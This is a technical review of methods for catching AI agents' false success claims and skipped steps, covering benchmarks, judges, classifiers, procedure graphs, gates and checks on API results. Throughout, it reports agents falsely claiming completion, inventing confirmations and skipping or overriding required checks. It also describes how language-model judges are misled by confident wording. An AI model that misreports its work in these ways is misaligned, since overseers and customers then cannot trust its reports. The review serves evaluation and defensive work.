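Advani's study of false claims is the most detailed, with 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, retailer or telecom company. The benchmark compares the final state of each run with the required one, and 1,730 runs failed.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for two sets of phrases. The first set contained phrases used to claim completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set"), and the second contained phrases used to admit failure or hand over the case ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). Advani classed a run as a false success if its message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

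| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom domain, the customer can also check and change part of the environment, while in the other domains only the agent can. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims, or that fewer remain at the end, when someone else can check the environment. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and may differ in other ways.

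The rate of false claims also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in about 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the runs that Advani inspected, it reasoned that the action should have worked, then reported success without checking the database. We can't conclude from one model that reasoning causes false claims, but it didn't prevent them here.

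Sorting runs by their wording is an obvious weak point, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, and separate tests check what they did. The runs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded success whenever they finished, which made the field uninformative. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim, and the agents claimed success in 1,425 (76%) of them. These two designs recorded success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success claims were false.

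The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, which is consistent with stopping too early.

### Why language-model judges missed the false claims

Companies often monitor agents with a *judge*, a second language model that reads the trace and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge received the trace in five formats, for example with a checklist, without the closing message, or with all of the agent's own words removed. No combination of judge and format separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

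Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 0.64, without the closing message, and scored 0.58 with it. Three of the other four judges also did better without it. Advani concludes that the judges treated confident wording as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, the judges rated those that claimed success as more complete than those that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap is partly justified, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. The judges' main weakness is that they could barely distinguish false claims of success from true ones.

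Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 0.63, no better than before. Even with the specification, the judges had to work out from the transcript what had changed, because none of the prompts included the final database.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from graded runs which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they scored about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from thousands of graded runs in the same domains, whereas the judges saw no examples. The classifiers also take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

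On AppWorld, a classifier that read only the sequence of calls scored 0.95, but this result is less useful because the data contain false successes and honest failures but no true successes. The classifier therefore learned to tell which failed agents had claimed success, which the agent's own status field already shows. The judges' low AppWorld scores, at most 0.54, have the same problem. A judge that correctly recognized every one of these runs as a failure would not rank either group above the other, and would score about 0.5. Only the tau2-bench comparison, 0.83 against 0.64, tests whether a monitor can distinguish true claims of success from false ones.

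The AppWorld classifier may also have learned a pattern that newer agents don't follow. Its strongest signs of false success were reading data repeatedly and never changing anything. In the ThinkingBox study, at least 81% of failed runs included a call that changes records, so looking for runs that changed nothing would miss most of the failures.

Judges miss some false claims more often than others. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its judge could generally identify agents that claimed success when their tool calls showed otherwise, for example when an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the handbook attached. The paper gives no detection rate. A missing attachment is probably easier to see in a trace than a refund of the wrong amount, where the agent made the right tool call but got one number wrong.

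The same evaluation shows why false claims need to be caught early. While booking flights, an agent twice clicked a button and described the next page without looking at it. It then created two calendar events that listed the flights as "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete. Anyone who later checked the calendar would have found what looked like independent confirmation.

### Using a weak detector to choose what to review

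A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 can't replace a look at the database, but it can help choose which runs a person should examine. In Advani's tau2-bench data, about 7% of the runs that either succeeded or claimed to were false successes. Suppose, then, that a company has 10,000 runs reported as successes, of which 700 are false. Advani's results at three review levels translate into these numbers:

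| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 360 | 140 | 340 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 2,000 | about 620 | 1,380 | 80 |

A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 70 false successes, so reviewers find roughly seven times as many by following the flags. But half of the flags they review are false alarms, and 200 customers still have a false message. Reviewing a second thousand flags catches only about 120 more false successes. How much to review depends on the costs of a review and a missed failure, and is calculated later in the workflow.

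These numbers are probably optimistic for unfamiliar requests. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks and 0.94 when training and test runs could share tasks. The three review levels together imply an AUROC of about 0.9, which is closer to the 0.94.

Advani also reports that the classifier catches 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. However, the two weren't tested on comparable data. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of all runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% looks worse than it is. If the judge's hit and false-alarm rates held for the 10,000 runs above, it would catch roughly 110 false successes with 1,000 flags. The classifier would still catch far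 more, at 500, but the judge's figures come from about 200 runs and have wide margins of error.

A more basic worry is that the classifier may only have relearned the phrases used to define false success. In Advani's checks, a human reader agreed with the phrase-based labels in 91.5% of 200 failed runs, although the sample excluded ambiguous ones. Removing the classifier's 30 most important terms changed its AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one that saw only that message, so the signal is spread across the conversation. However, at least the 30-term test allowed the same tasks in training and testing, so the classifier may partly have recognized tasks on which agents often fail.

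The detector also performs worse outside the domain it was trained on. The best version's score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. It recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A shop could collect such examples by reading back the payment records of a few hundred refunds, but reading back the records is itself a better check than the detector. Classifiers are most useful where reading back the state is too slow or expensive to do for every run.

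### Checkers that can look at the result

An agent may claim to have finished even when it has evidence that it failed. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, found that Claude Code ended 82% of its failed episodes with a claim of completion, and Codex 71%. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh judge, shown only the last camera images that the agent had already received, recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. This judge succeeded where Advani's judges struggled, perhaps because it saw pictures of the result without the agent's confident account of it. Telling the agents which individual actions had failed helped much less, reducing the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 81.2%.

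Requiring a check before the agent reports that it has finished can reduce false claims. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs, with and without a check that the requested result held. The check cut the rate of wrong final claims by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 38). The reduction was 52 points in the 27 pairs where the agent had completed only part of a task and overstated what it had done. The check did not help a GPT model, because it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors.

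Code that reads an application's exact state is usually more reliable than a model that looks at a recording of the agent's work. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The code matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge that searched the trace for evidence matched it on 95. For example, the judge could see only a small window of a terminal and had to guess the rest.

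Someone has to write that code for every task, though. A judge that can open files and click through the application would avoid this, but so far the gains are modest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested such judges on desktop, mobile and web tasks and measured how often they agreed with a programmed check. Among judges using the same small model, those given only screenshots agreed in 63–65% of cases, while one that could also send a second model to inspect the live environment agreed in 70%. Training it in what to inspect and when to stop raised this to 74%. The much larger GPT-5.4, with the same access but no such training, reached only 68–69%.

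One of their examples shows why access alone isn't enough. To check whether every slide in a presentation had notes, GPT-5.4 requested a full slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for one slide without notes, found one and stopped. Inspecting a system can also change it, so a judge that checks refunds should have read-only access to the payment system.

Another approach is to have a model write the checking code before any runs take place. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent do this for each of 58 tau2-bench tasks. Each checker receives the messages from the run and the state of the database before and after it. If the database can settle a question, the checker relies on it over the transcript, because a transcript is the easiest evidence to fake. The researchers removed the last database change from some of the test runs, which made them similar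 to runs in which an agent falsely claims success.

They measured agreement with the benchmark's official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. The generated checkers reached 0.79. If chance agreement were 50%, this would mean agreement on about 90% of runs. Using the same model, seven general-purpose coding agents without the added instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.73, so the instructions made a large difference. The researchers had developed their method on these tasks, however, and on Terminal-Bench, which they had not used for development, it scored only 0.47. The checkers' mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work, which cost a reviewer time but don't hide a failure.

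Zhang and colleagues also instruct the checker to mark a requirement as unchecked if none of its evidence can show whether the agent met it. A refund checker that sees only the payment database would have to mark the eligibility lookup as unchecked, because reading a policy leaves no record in that database.

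## Finding steps that were skipped

The trace can show whether the refund agent looked up the return policy. But it lists only the steps the agent took, so finding a skipped step also requires a list of the steps it should have taken. A confidence score can't replace that list, because a skipped step has no output to score.

### Comparing the trace with the required steps

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, describe a way to make this comparison. It builds on conformance checking, in which analysts compare a company's event logs with a model of how its processes should run. It has four stages:

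1. Write the whole procedure as a graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow from one step to another means that the first must come before the second. Rules that apply throughout, such as protecting private data, go in a separate list.
2. Keep only the steps that apply to this request. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, that step drops out for a $60 refund. Otherwise the agent would seem to have skipped it.
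3. Extract from the trace what the agent did, with a quotation as evidence for each action. A program discards any action whose quotation is missing or doesn't appear in the trace. The model that does the extraction never sees the required steps, so it can't fill one in because it expects to find it.
4. Match the actions to the required steps and report whatever is left over on either side.

For the run that skipped the eligibility check, the result looks like this:

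| Required step | Must come after | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | – | A reply that names the shoes the customer is returning |
| Find the order | Read the request | A call to the order database |
| Check eligibility | Find the order | None |
| Compute the amount | Find the order | A calculation |
| Issue the refund | Check eligibility; compute the amount | A call to the payment service |
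| Tell the customer | Issue the refund | The closing message |

*Recall* is the share of required steps for which the trace contains evidence:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{required steps with matching evidence}}{\text{all required steps}}=\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83$$

The order happened to be eligible, so the refund was correct by luck and the run is a corrupt success.

Two more scores, order and precision, help identify the type of fault. The order score is 4/6, or 0.67, because two of the graph's six arrows touch the eligibility check and fail. *Precision* is the share of the agent's actions that match a required step. It is 5/5 here, but it would fall to 5/6 if the agent had also changed the customer's address. An omission therefore lowers recall and the order score but does not change precision.

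Recall is a poor basis for passing a run, because a single omission lowers it less in a longer procedure. The requests in ContractEval involve about ten steps on average, and removing one left an average recall of 0.90. Accepting every run above 0.85 would let most of these through. It is safer to report which step is missing and fail any run that lacks a mandatory one.

The benchmark *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with about 13 criteria per task. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the top configurations' scores.

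Panavas and colleagues also saw agents perform a required check and then act against its result. If the refund agent looks up the policy, learns that the return period has expired and pays anyway, recall is still 1.0. The graph must therefore include both the step and its condition, so that the payment counts as valid only after the check passes.

### Why a judge that reads the trace still misses omissions

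A simpler method would be to give the trace to a language model and ask whether anything is missing. To test this, Singh and colleagues wrote graphs for ten procedures, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and customer service. For each procedure, they prepared 20 requests and a faultless run for each request. They then made six altered copies of each run, each with one fault: a missing step, a wrong branch, two steps in the wrong order, an extra action, a broken general rule or an invalid output. They showed the resulting 1,400 cases to four judges: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B.

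| Checker | Correct verdicts | Faulty runs caught | Omissions correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges that saw only the final response (average) | 49.5% | 42% | 0% |
| Judges that also saw the trace (average) | 57.0% | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 with the trace | 75.1% | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 with the graph of required steps | 75.1% | 71% | 22% |
| Graph matching, with hand-checked graphs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

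The verdicts in the first column are even weaker than they look. Since 1,200 of the 1,400 runs contain a fault, a checker that rejected every run would be right 86% of the time.

The zero for judges that saw only the response is unsurprising, because a skipped check may leave no mark on the answer. The results for GPT-5.4 are more worrying. It approved 150 of the 200 runs with a missing step when given the trace, and 157 when also given the graph, so the problem was apparently not a lack of information about which steps were required. GPT-5.4 gave one overall verdict, whereas the matching program has to find evidence for each step separately. A company that uses a judge should probably require it to find evidence for each step too.

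The perfect score for graph matching came from an easy test. Singh and colleagues made the faulty graphs from known good ones and then had the program compare the two. They present the result as a check that the scores respond correctly to each type of fault.

If nobody has written down the required steps, a model has to rely on its general knowledge of how such tasks are usually done. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge in 12 models, using 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow.

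| Task | Best result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing step from four options | 78.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 73.6% |
| Find the step that belongs to another procedure | 71.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 66.5% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63.0% |

For procedures with nine or more steps, GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order only 33.1% of the time. Several smaller models chose the missing step at about the 25% rate expected from guessing.

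Choosing the missing step is easier than auditing a real run in one important respect, because the models were told that a step was missing and where, while an auditor doesn't know whether there is a gap. But flaws in the benchmark account for some of the errors. In a sample of 200 procedures, most annotators agreed that the steps were correct in only 81.5%, and some shuffled steps have more than one valid order. The scores also come from everyday tasks, where a model can use general knowledge to infer, for example, that a cake needs an oven. It can't infer from general knowledge that a particular shop requires a manager's approval above $500.

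### Letting a model gather the evidence or write the graph

Checking every trace by hand would take too long, so a model normally has to extract the evidence. Singh and colleagues kept the hand-checked graphs of required steps and had each of the four models extract the evidence.

| Model extracting the evidence | Runs given the right label | False alarms among faultless runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 0% |
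| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.6% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 39.5% |

Every faulty run was flagged with all four models, and all 200 omissions got the correct label with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.4. The errors were false alarms and wrong labels. All 25 false alarms with GPT-5.4 reported a missing step that the agent had performed. At that rate, if 50 of a shop's 1,000 runs skipped a step, reviewers would receive about 119 false alarms along with 50 correct alerts.

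Part of the trouble may lie in the matching, which compares the words in two descriptions. The program calculates

$$\text{score}=0.65\times\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{all distinct words}}+0.35\times\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the shorter description}}$$

and rejects any pair below 0.35. Suppose the required step is "check refund eligibility". If the extractor writes "check order eligibility", two of four distinct words match and the score is 0.56. If it writes "look up return policy", no words match, the score is zero, and the program reports a missing step even though the agent did the work.

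A shop can avoid this for any step that involves a tool, because it knows which tool looks up the policy. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, to write rules about the order of tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Ordinary code can then check the trace without a model's judgment. Such rules are less useful for steps that are only conversation, such as explaining a fee to a customer.

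Writing the graph is harder to automate than extracting evidence. When Singh and colleagues had models turn a complete procedure into a graph, the models found 17% to 55% of the steps and at most 31% of the arrows. If a step is missing from the graph, comparing a run with the graph can't reveal that the run skipped it. The models did much better at selecting the steps that apply to a given request, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 0.965.

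A more careful process may still produce usable graphs. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn three customer-service policies into graphs in six stages, with automatic checks for missing tools and unreachable steps. They then compared the graphs with the policies by hand and used them without edits. A shop could likewise have a model write the first version and someone who knows the policy review it.

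### How many successful runs break the procedure

Cao and colleagues call their method Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. A GPT-5 judge checked the runs on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Of the runs counted as successful, between 27% and 78% failed on at least one point.

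| Model | Retail: correct end state | Retail: also passed all six | Airline: correct end state | Airline: also passed all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Judged by its end states, Mistral-Large-3 is the better retail agent of the lower two. It falls well behind Kimi-K2-Thinking once the procedure counts.

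These figures do not measure how often agents skip steps. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and found that only 24–35% of the violations were actions that broke the policy, a category that includes forbidden actions as well as missing ones. Many of the other violations were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund total. They confirmed about 94–95% of the corrupt successes that the judge had reported, but this check couldn't reveal violations the judge had overlooked, and ContractEval suggests that judges overlook most omissions. The true rate of skipped steps could therefore be well below the headline range, but some runs counted as clean could also contain undetected omissions.

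AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check traces against them. It found at least one violation in 48 of 58 (83%) Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score. That figure may mix trivial faults with serious ones. The rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message accounts for 62% of the violations in all the model's runs, including those that failed the task. The paper doesn't report how many of the 48 runs would still have a violation without this rule.

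The objection is a good reason to distrust the total, but the individual counts are still useful. AgentPex found 30 cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed a record without rereading it to confirm the change. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this. All three models had similar task success rates, between 37.5% and 41.4%, so a shop that looked only at end states would have had no reason to avoid o4-mini for work that requires an identity check.

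Kang and colleagues provide better evidence that serious violations are common too. Two of them independently listed the steps required for telecom support, then reconciled their lists. The steps included identifying the customer, diagnosing the problem before trying to fix it, getting consent, applying fixes in the right order and verifying the result. None of these concerns message format. In its successful runs, GPT-5.4 passed 86.4% of the checks that applied, but it passed all of them in only 35.4% of those runs. Telecom is probably a hard case, since 54% of its policy requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 4–5% in retail and airline.

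A team should decide which rules are mandatory before counting violations. It can then fail any run that breaks a mandatory rule and track how often the other rules are broken over time. It should also check for overlapping rules, because AgentPex can count one mistake twice if it extracts the same instruction as both a formatting rule and a workflow rule.

### When the agent takes another valid route

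A capable agent may do a job properly in a way the checklist's author didn't foresee. Checks that compare a run with a single reference solution are especially likely to penalize such runs.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* illustrates this problem in database queries. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions under each of three prompts, and a program compared the filters, joins and other operations in its queries with those in a reference query. Depending on the prompt, 46–59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed this comparison. Some of these answers were probably right by luck. For instance, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts can still return the right region as the most profitable. But the program also rejects valid queries if it can't establish that they are equivalent to the reference, so the percentages include legitimate alternatives too. They are also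 imprecise because each prompt produced only 20 to 24 correct answers. For the prompt with a rate of 55%, the 95% confidence interval is 31.5% to 76.9%.

AgentPex has a similar weakness. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel any duplicates, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex reported a missing step because a model had predicted a plan for the task that included reading the reservations again afterwards, which the agent didn't do. Rereading them is sensible, but skipping that step is a violation only if the airline's rules require it.

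Writing the required steps as a *partial order* partly solves this, because it fixes the order of two steps only if a chain of arrows connects them. In the refund graph, no chain connects checking eligibility and computing the amount, so the agent can do either first. Singh and colleagues also let an agent combine neighboring steps or describe them in its own words, as long as the trace contains evidence that it met each requirement.

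A partial order allows the required steps to happen in a different sequence, but not to be replaced by other steps. If staff may also confirm eligibility by asking a supervisor, somebody has to add this to the graph as an alternative to the policy lookup. Cao and colleagues found that benchmark designers had also overlooked such alternatives in a few of the airline cases. When a checker reports a missing step, the reviewer should therefore consider whether the agent skipped something or the graph lacks a valid route. Reports caused by missing routes should become rarer as reviewers correct the graph.

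### Blocking a step until its prerequisites are done

Comparing the trace with the graph after a run can reveal that the agent never checked eligibility, but by then the customer has the money. A *gate* in the harness could have blocked the payment call until the trace contained a successful eligibility check.

A gate can only enforce a step that must come before another action. If the agent calls the payment service before checking eligibility, for example, the gate can block the call. But as Elkoussy and Perez point out, some rules can't be broken until the run is over. If the agent hasn't yet told the customer about the refund, it might still do so in its next message, so a final step like this needs a check at the end of the run.

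The response to a blocked call also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Blocking a bad call and explaining why improved compliance in five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, since the agent lost its chance to recover. When the gate blocked a call with an explanation, the agent could get the same call through by repeating it. Few agents did this, but payment calls need a gate that blocks repeated attempts too.

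Gates that check only database changes can also act too late. Much of telecom troubleshooting consists of questions and instructions to the customer, which these gates do not check. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed the task with every required step in 17.5% of all telecom runs when it had no safeguard, and in 13.1% when it had a gate of this kind. The rate rose to 56.2% with PolicyGuide, which used a second model to track the agent's position in the graph and send it the next unmet step before each reply. This cost about $0.40 per conversation. Putting the graph in the agent's instructions did not make the agent more consistent on tasks that required a change to the records.

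Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared several strengths of intervention directly. They simulated procurement projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions others that are already finished. A project counted as a success only if the agent did every step it should have done, exactly once, and nothing else. These are the success rates of Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps:

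| What the agent received | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, based on a separate record that the model compiled from the user's plan | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist helped little, even though it showed the agent which steps were finished. Reasoning narrowed the differences so much that no row was reliably better than the one above it. Without a gate, the most common failure was repeating a step, so these gains don't measure how well a gate prevents skipped steps.

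With the gate in place, most of the remaining errors were omissions, because the gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 omissions across ten test configurations of Qwen3-235B. In 35 of them, the gate had wrongly recorded a step as blocked and refused correct work. In another 17, the agent declined to do a step that the gate had told it to do, and in the remaining 16 it entered a wrong code or order number.

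The gate also has to match each user request to the right step, and even a few wrong matches can make many projects fail. When a different model reworded the users' requests, the gate still matched about 98% of messages correctly, but the share of successful projects fell from 100% to 78%. After a wrong match, the gate may report that a step is already done, and an agent that follows the gate then skips it. In the shop, if a customer has two orders and one has already been refunded, the gate could match a request about the other order to the refunded one and block the second refund.

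An agent can report success for an action that was refused. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused an action by a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's message to the user still read as though it had done the work. The agent received the refusal only in the next turn, after it had written the message. When the harness reported the refusal immediately, none of 89 messages had this problem.

Gates work best when records are enough to determine whether an action is allowed. A gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on tau2-bench airline tasks from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. PM-Bench requires an agent to recognize from ordinary text that something has become due. On that benchmark, a gate that enforced a model's judgment lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%.

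Even a gate with accurate records can miss a violation if it checks each step alone. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes runs in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. Suppose refunds above $100 need approval, and the agent pays three refunds of $60 on the same order. Each payment is below the limit, so a gate that checks only the current amount allows all three. To enforce the rule, the gate would have to add each new refund to the total already refunded on that order.

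## Checking what tools return, and deciding who acts on a failed check

The refund agent can take every step in the right order and still refund the wrong purchase if a tool returns a wrong result. For example, if the order search ignores the customer's name and returns somebody else's order, the eligibility check and the calculation will both run correctly on that order.

### When an API answers a different question

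Agents reach most of their tools through an *API*, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A *silent API failure* is a response that reports success but doesn't answer the request. The search service that found nobody under "vice_president" is one example, but an empty result at least looks odd. In *SilentProbe*, the same service gave a more convincing wrong answer when the researchers changed the format of another filter. The service expects a company size of 51 to 200 employees to be written as "51,200", which returned 28,417 people. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

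*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research APIs for silent failures. The researchers sent each API a correct request and two or three requests with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200.

| API | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
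|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The smaller errors may do more harm, because few readers would question a count that is 1.6 times too large. Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In total, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The study doesn't measure how often agents send such requests.

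Some APIs ignore unknown filters by design. In FHIR Chat's *Unsupported search parameters* (2016), a discussion of a standard for exchanging health records, Grahame Grieve explained that a server may ignore a filter it doesn't support, return more results than expected, and list the filters it used in a link in the response. LinuxForHealth's server for these records is strict by default, but in its lenient mode the client has to read that link to learn which filters the server applied. A harness can automatically compare the filters in the request with those in the link.

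*SilentProbe* also found that silent failure depends largely on whether an API's *schema*, its machine-readable description, states which values a filter accepts. The researchers sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. None of the 111 invalid requests failed silently when the schema stated the rule, but 44 of 61 did when only the written documentation stated it. Nearly all of the 111 rejections came from an intermediary that checks requests against the schema before passing them on. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs this intermediary, but a team could build the same check into its own harness.

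The documentation for one filter gave only one of its 18 accepted values as an example. The models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 attempts once the schema listed the accepted values. Invalid values produced empty responses, from which agents rarely recovered. In 94 runs that ended with an empty response, agents told the user that no such records existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. In 11 runs, the agent tried another value first but did not find a valid one.

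### Checks that need no known answer

A harness usually doesn't know the right answer, but it can test whether several answers fit together. Suppose a catalog contains 120 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver, and an agent asks how many human liver samples there are. The harness sends two more queries, one for human samples that are not from the liver and one for all human samples. The counts must satisfy

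$$N(\text{human, liver})+N(\text{human, not liver})=N(\text{human}).$$

A correct API gives $30+90=120$. An API that ignores the tissue filter returns 120 every time, so the check fails because $120+120$ does not equal 120. SilentGuard, the harness introduced in the paper on silent API failures, checks this *count identity* for every condition in the query, because the API might ignore the species instead of the tissue. This takes two extra queries per condition.

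The identity holds only if every sample either matches a condition or doesn't. If 10 samples have no recorded tissue, a database may leave them out of both groups. The sum is then $30+80=110$, and the check rejects a correct count. Records that change between the queries can also cause a false alarm.

Other checks suit other kinds of request:

| Check | Example from the refund workflow | What it can miss |
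|---|---|---|
| Change a filter's value and see whether the count changes | Repeat an order search for a different month; an identical total suggests that the API ignored the month | Filters inside a free-text query |
| Test each record in a list against the request | Every order must belong to this customer, and none may appear twice | Orders that the API left out |
| Compare the request with the API's published parameter list | Reject "client_id" if the API accepts only "customer_id" | A wrong value in a valid filter |

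Changing the filter's value caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the real APIs had ignored. Between them, this check and the count identity also caught all 15 typos tested on the three APIs that ignore them, with no false alarms on the correct spellings.

When a search returns nothing, *SilentProbe* suggests repeating it without the suspect filter to see whether the filter removed every result. The harness should run this check separately and withhold the unfiltered result from the agent. One agent that dropped a filter on its own received 42,619,384 unfiltered rows.

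### Rules learned from clean responses

Many tools, such as one that books a courier, return nothing that a harness could add up. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) instead describes a monitor that learns rules from responses recorded while a tool was working properly. For example, if a price was positive in at least three responses and never zero or negative, the monitor adds a rule that the price must be positive. Other rules cover the categories a field may contain, the order of dates, and amounts that always change together. When a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a warning and a list of tools it could use to recover.

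On ToolMaze, a benchmark that corrupts some tool results in multi-step tasks, the monitor raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, a warning without the list of tools gave no measurable benefit, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The list apparently helped more than the warning because it gave the agents something else to try.

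Learned rules can be wrong because a correct response may be the first to break a pattern. In one audit, the monitor flagged 79.6% of corrupted results and 1.39% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 tool results were corrupted, the monitor would catch about 80 and raise about 138 false alarms.

The monitor did worse on faults modeled on Wu's incidents by someone who had not seen the types of rule it uses, detecting only about 46% of them. With one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in text. Learned rules also do little to detect an ignored filter, because a count of 120 looks as normal as a count of 30. In SilentGuard's tests, these rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a faulty API and in 6.2% of runs without one.

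### Reading back a change before repeating it

An agent that retries after a timeout can pay a refund twice if the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes code that reads the record before a retry and allows the retry only if the change is missing. Like the end-of-run database check, this code must compare every required field, but it catches the problem before the agent acts again.

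*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests this kind of check on GitHub by changing an issue (a bug report or task) and then reading back its title, text, status, labels and assignees. Reading back shows the current state but not who caused it, so a check for a refund would also pass if a colleague, rather than the agent, had issued it.

Some databases show a change only after a delay, so Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow three verdicts: done, not done and unknown. If the verdict is unknown, the code waits and checks again. Each request also carries an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same across attempts. A service that supports these keys performs the action only once, even if it receives the request several times.

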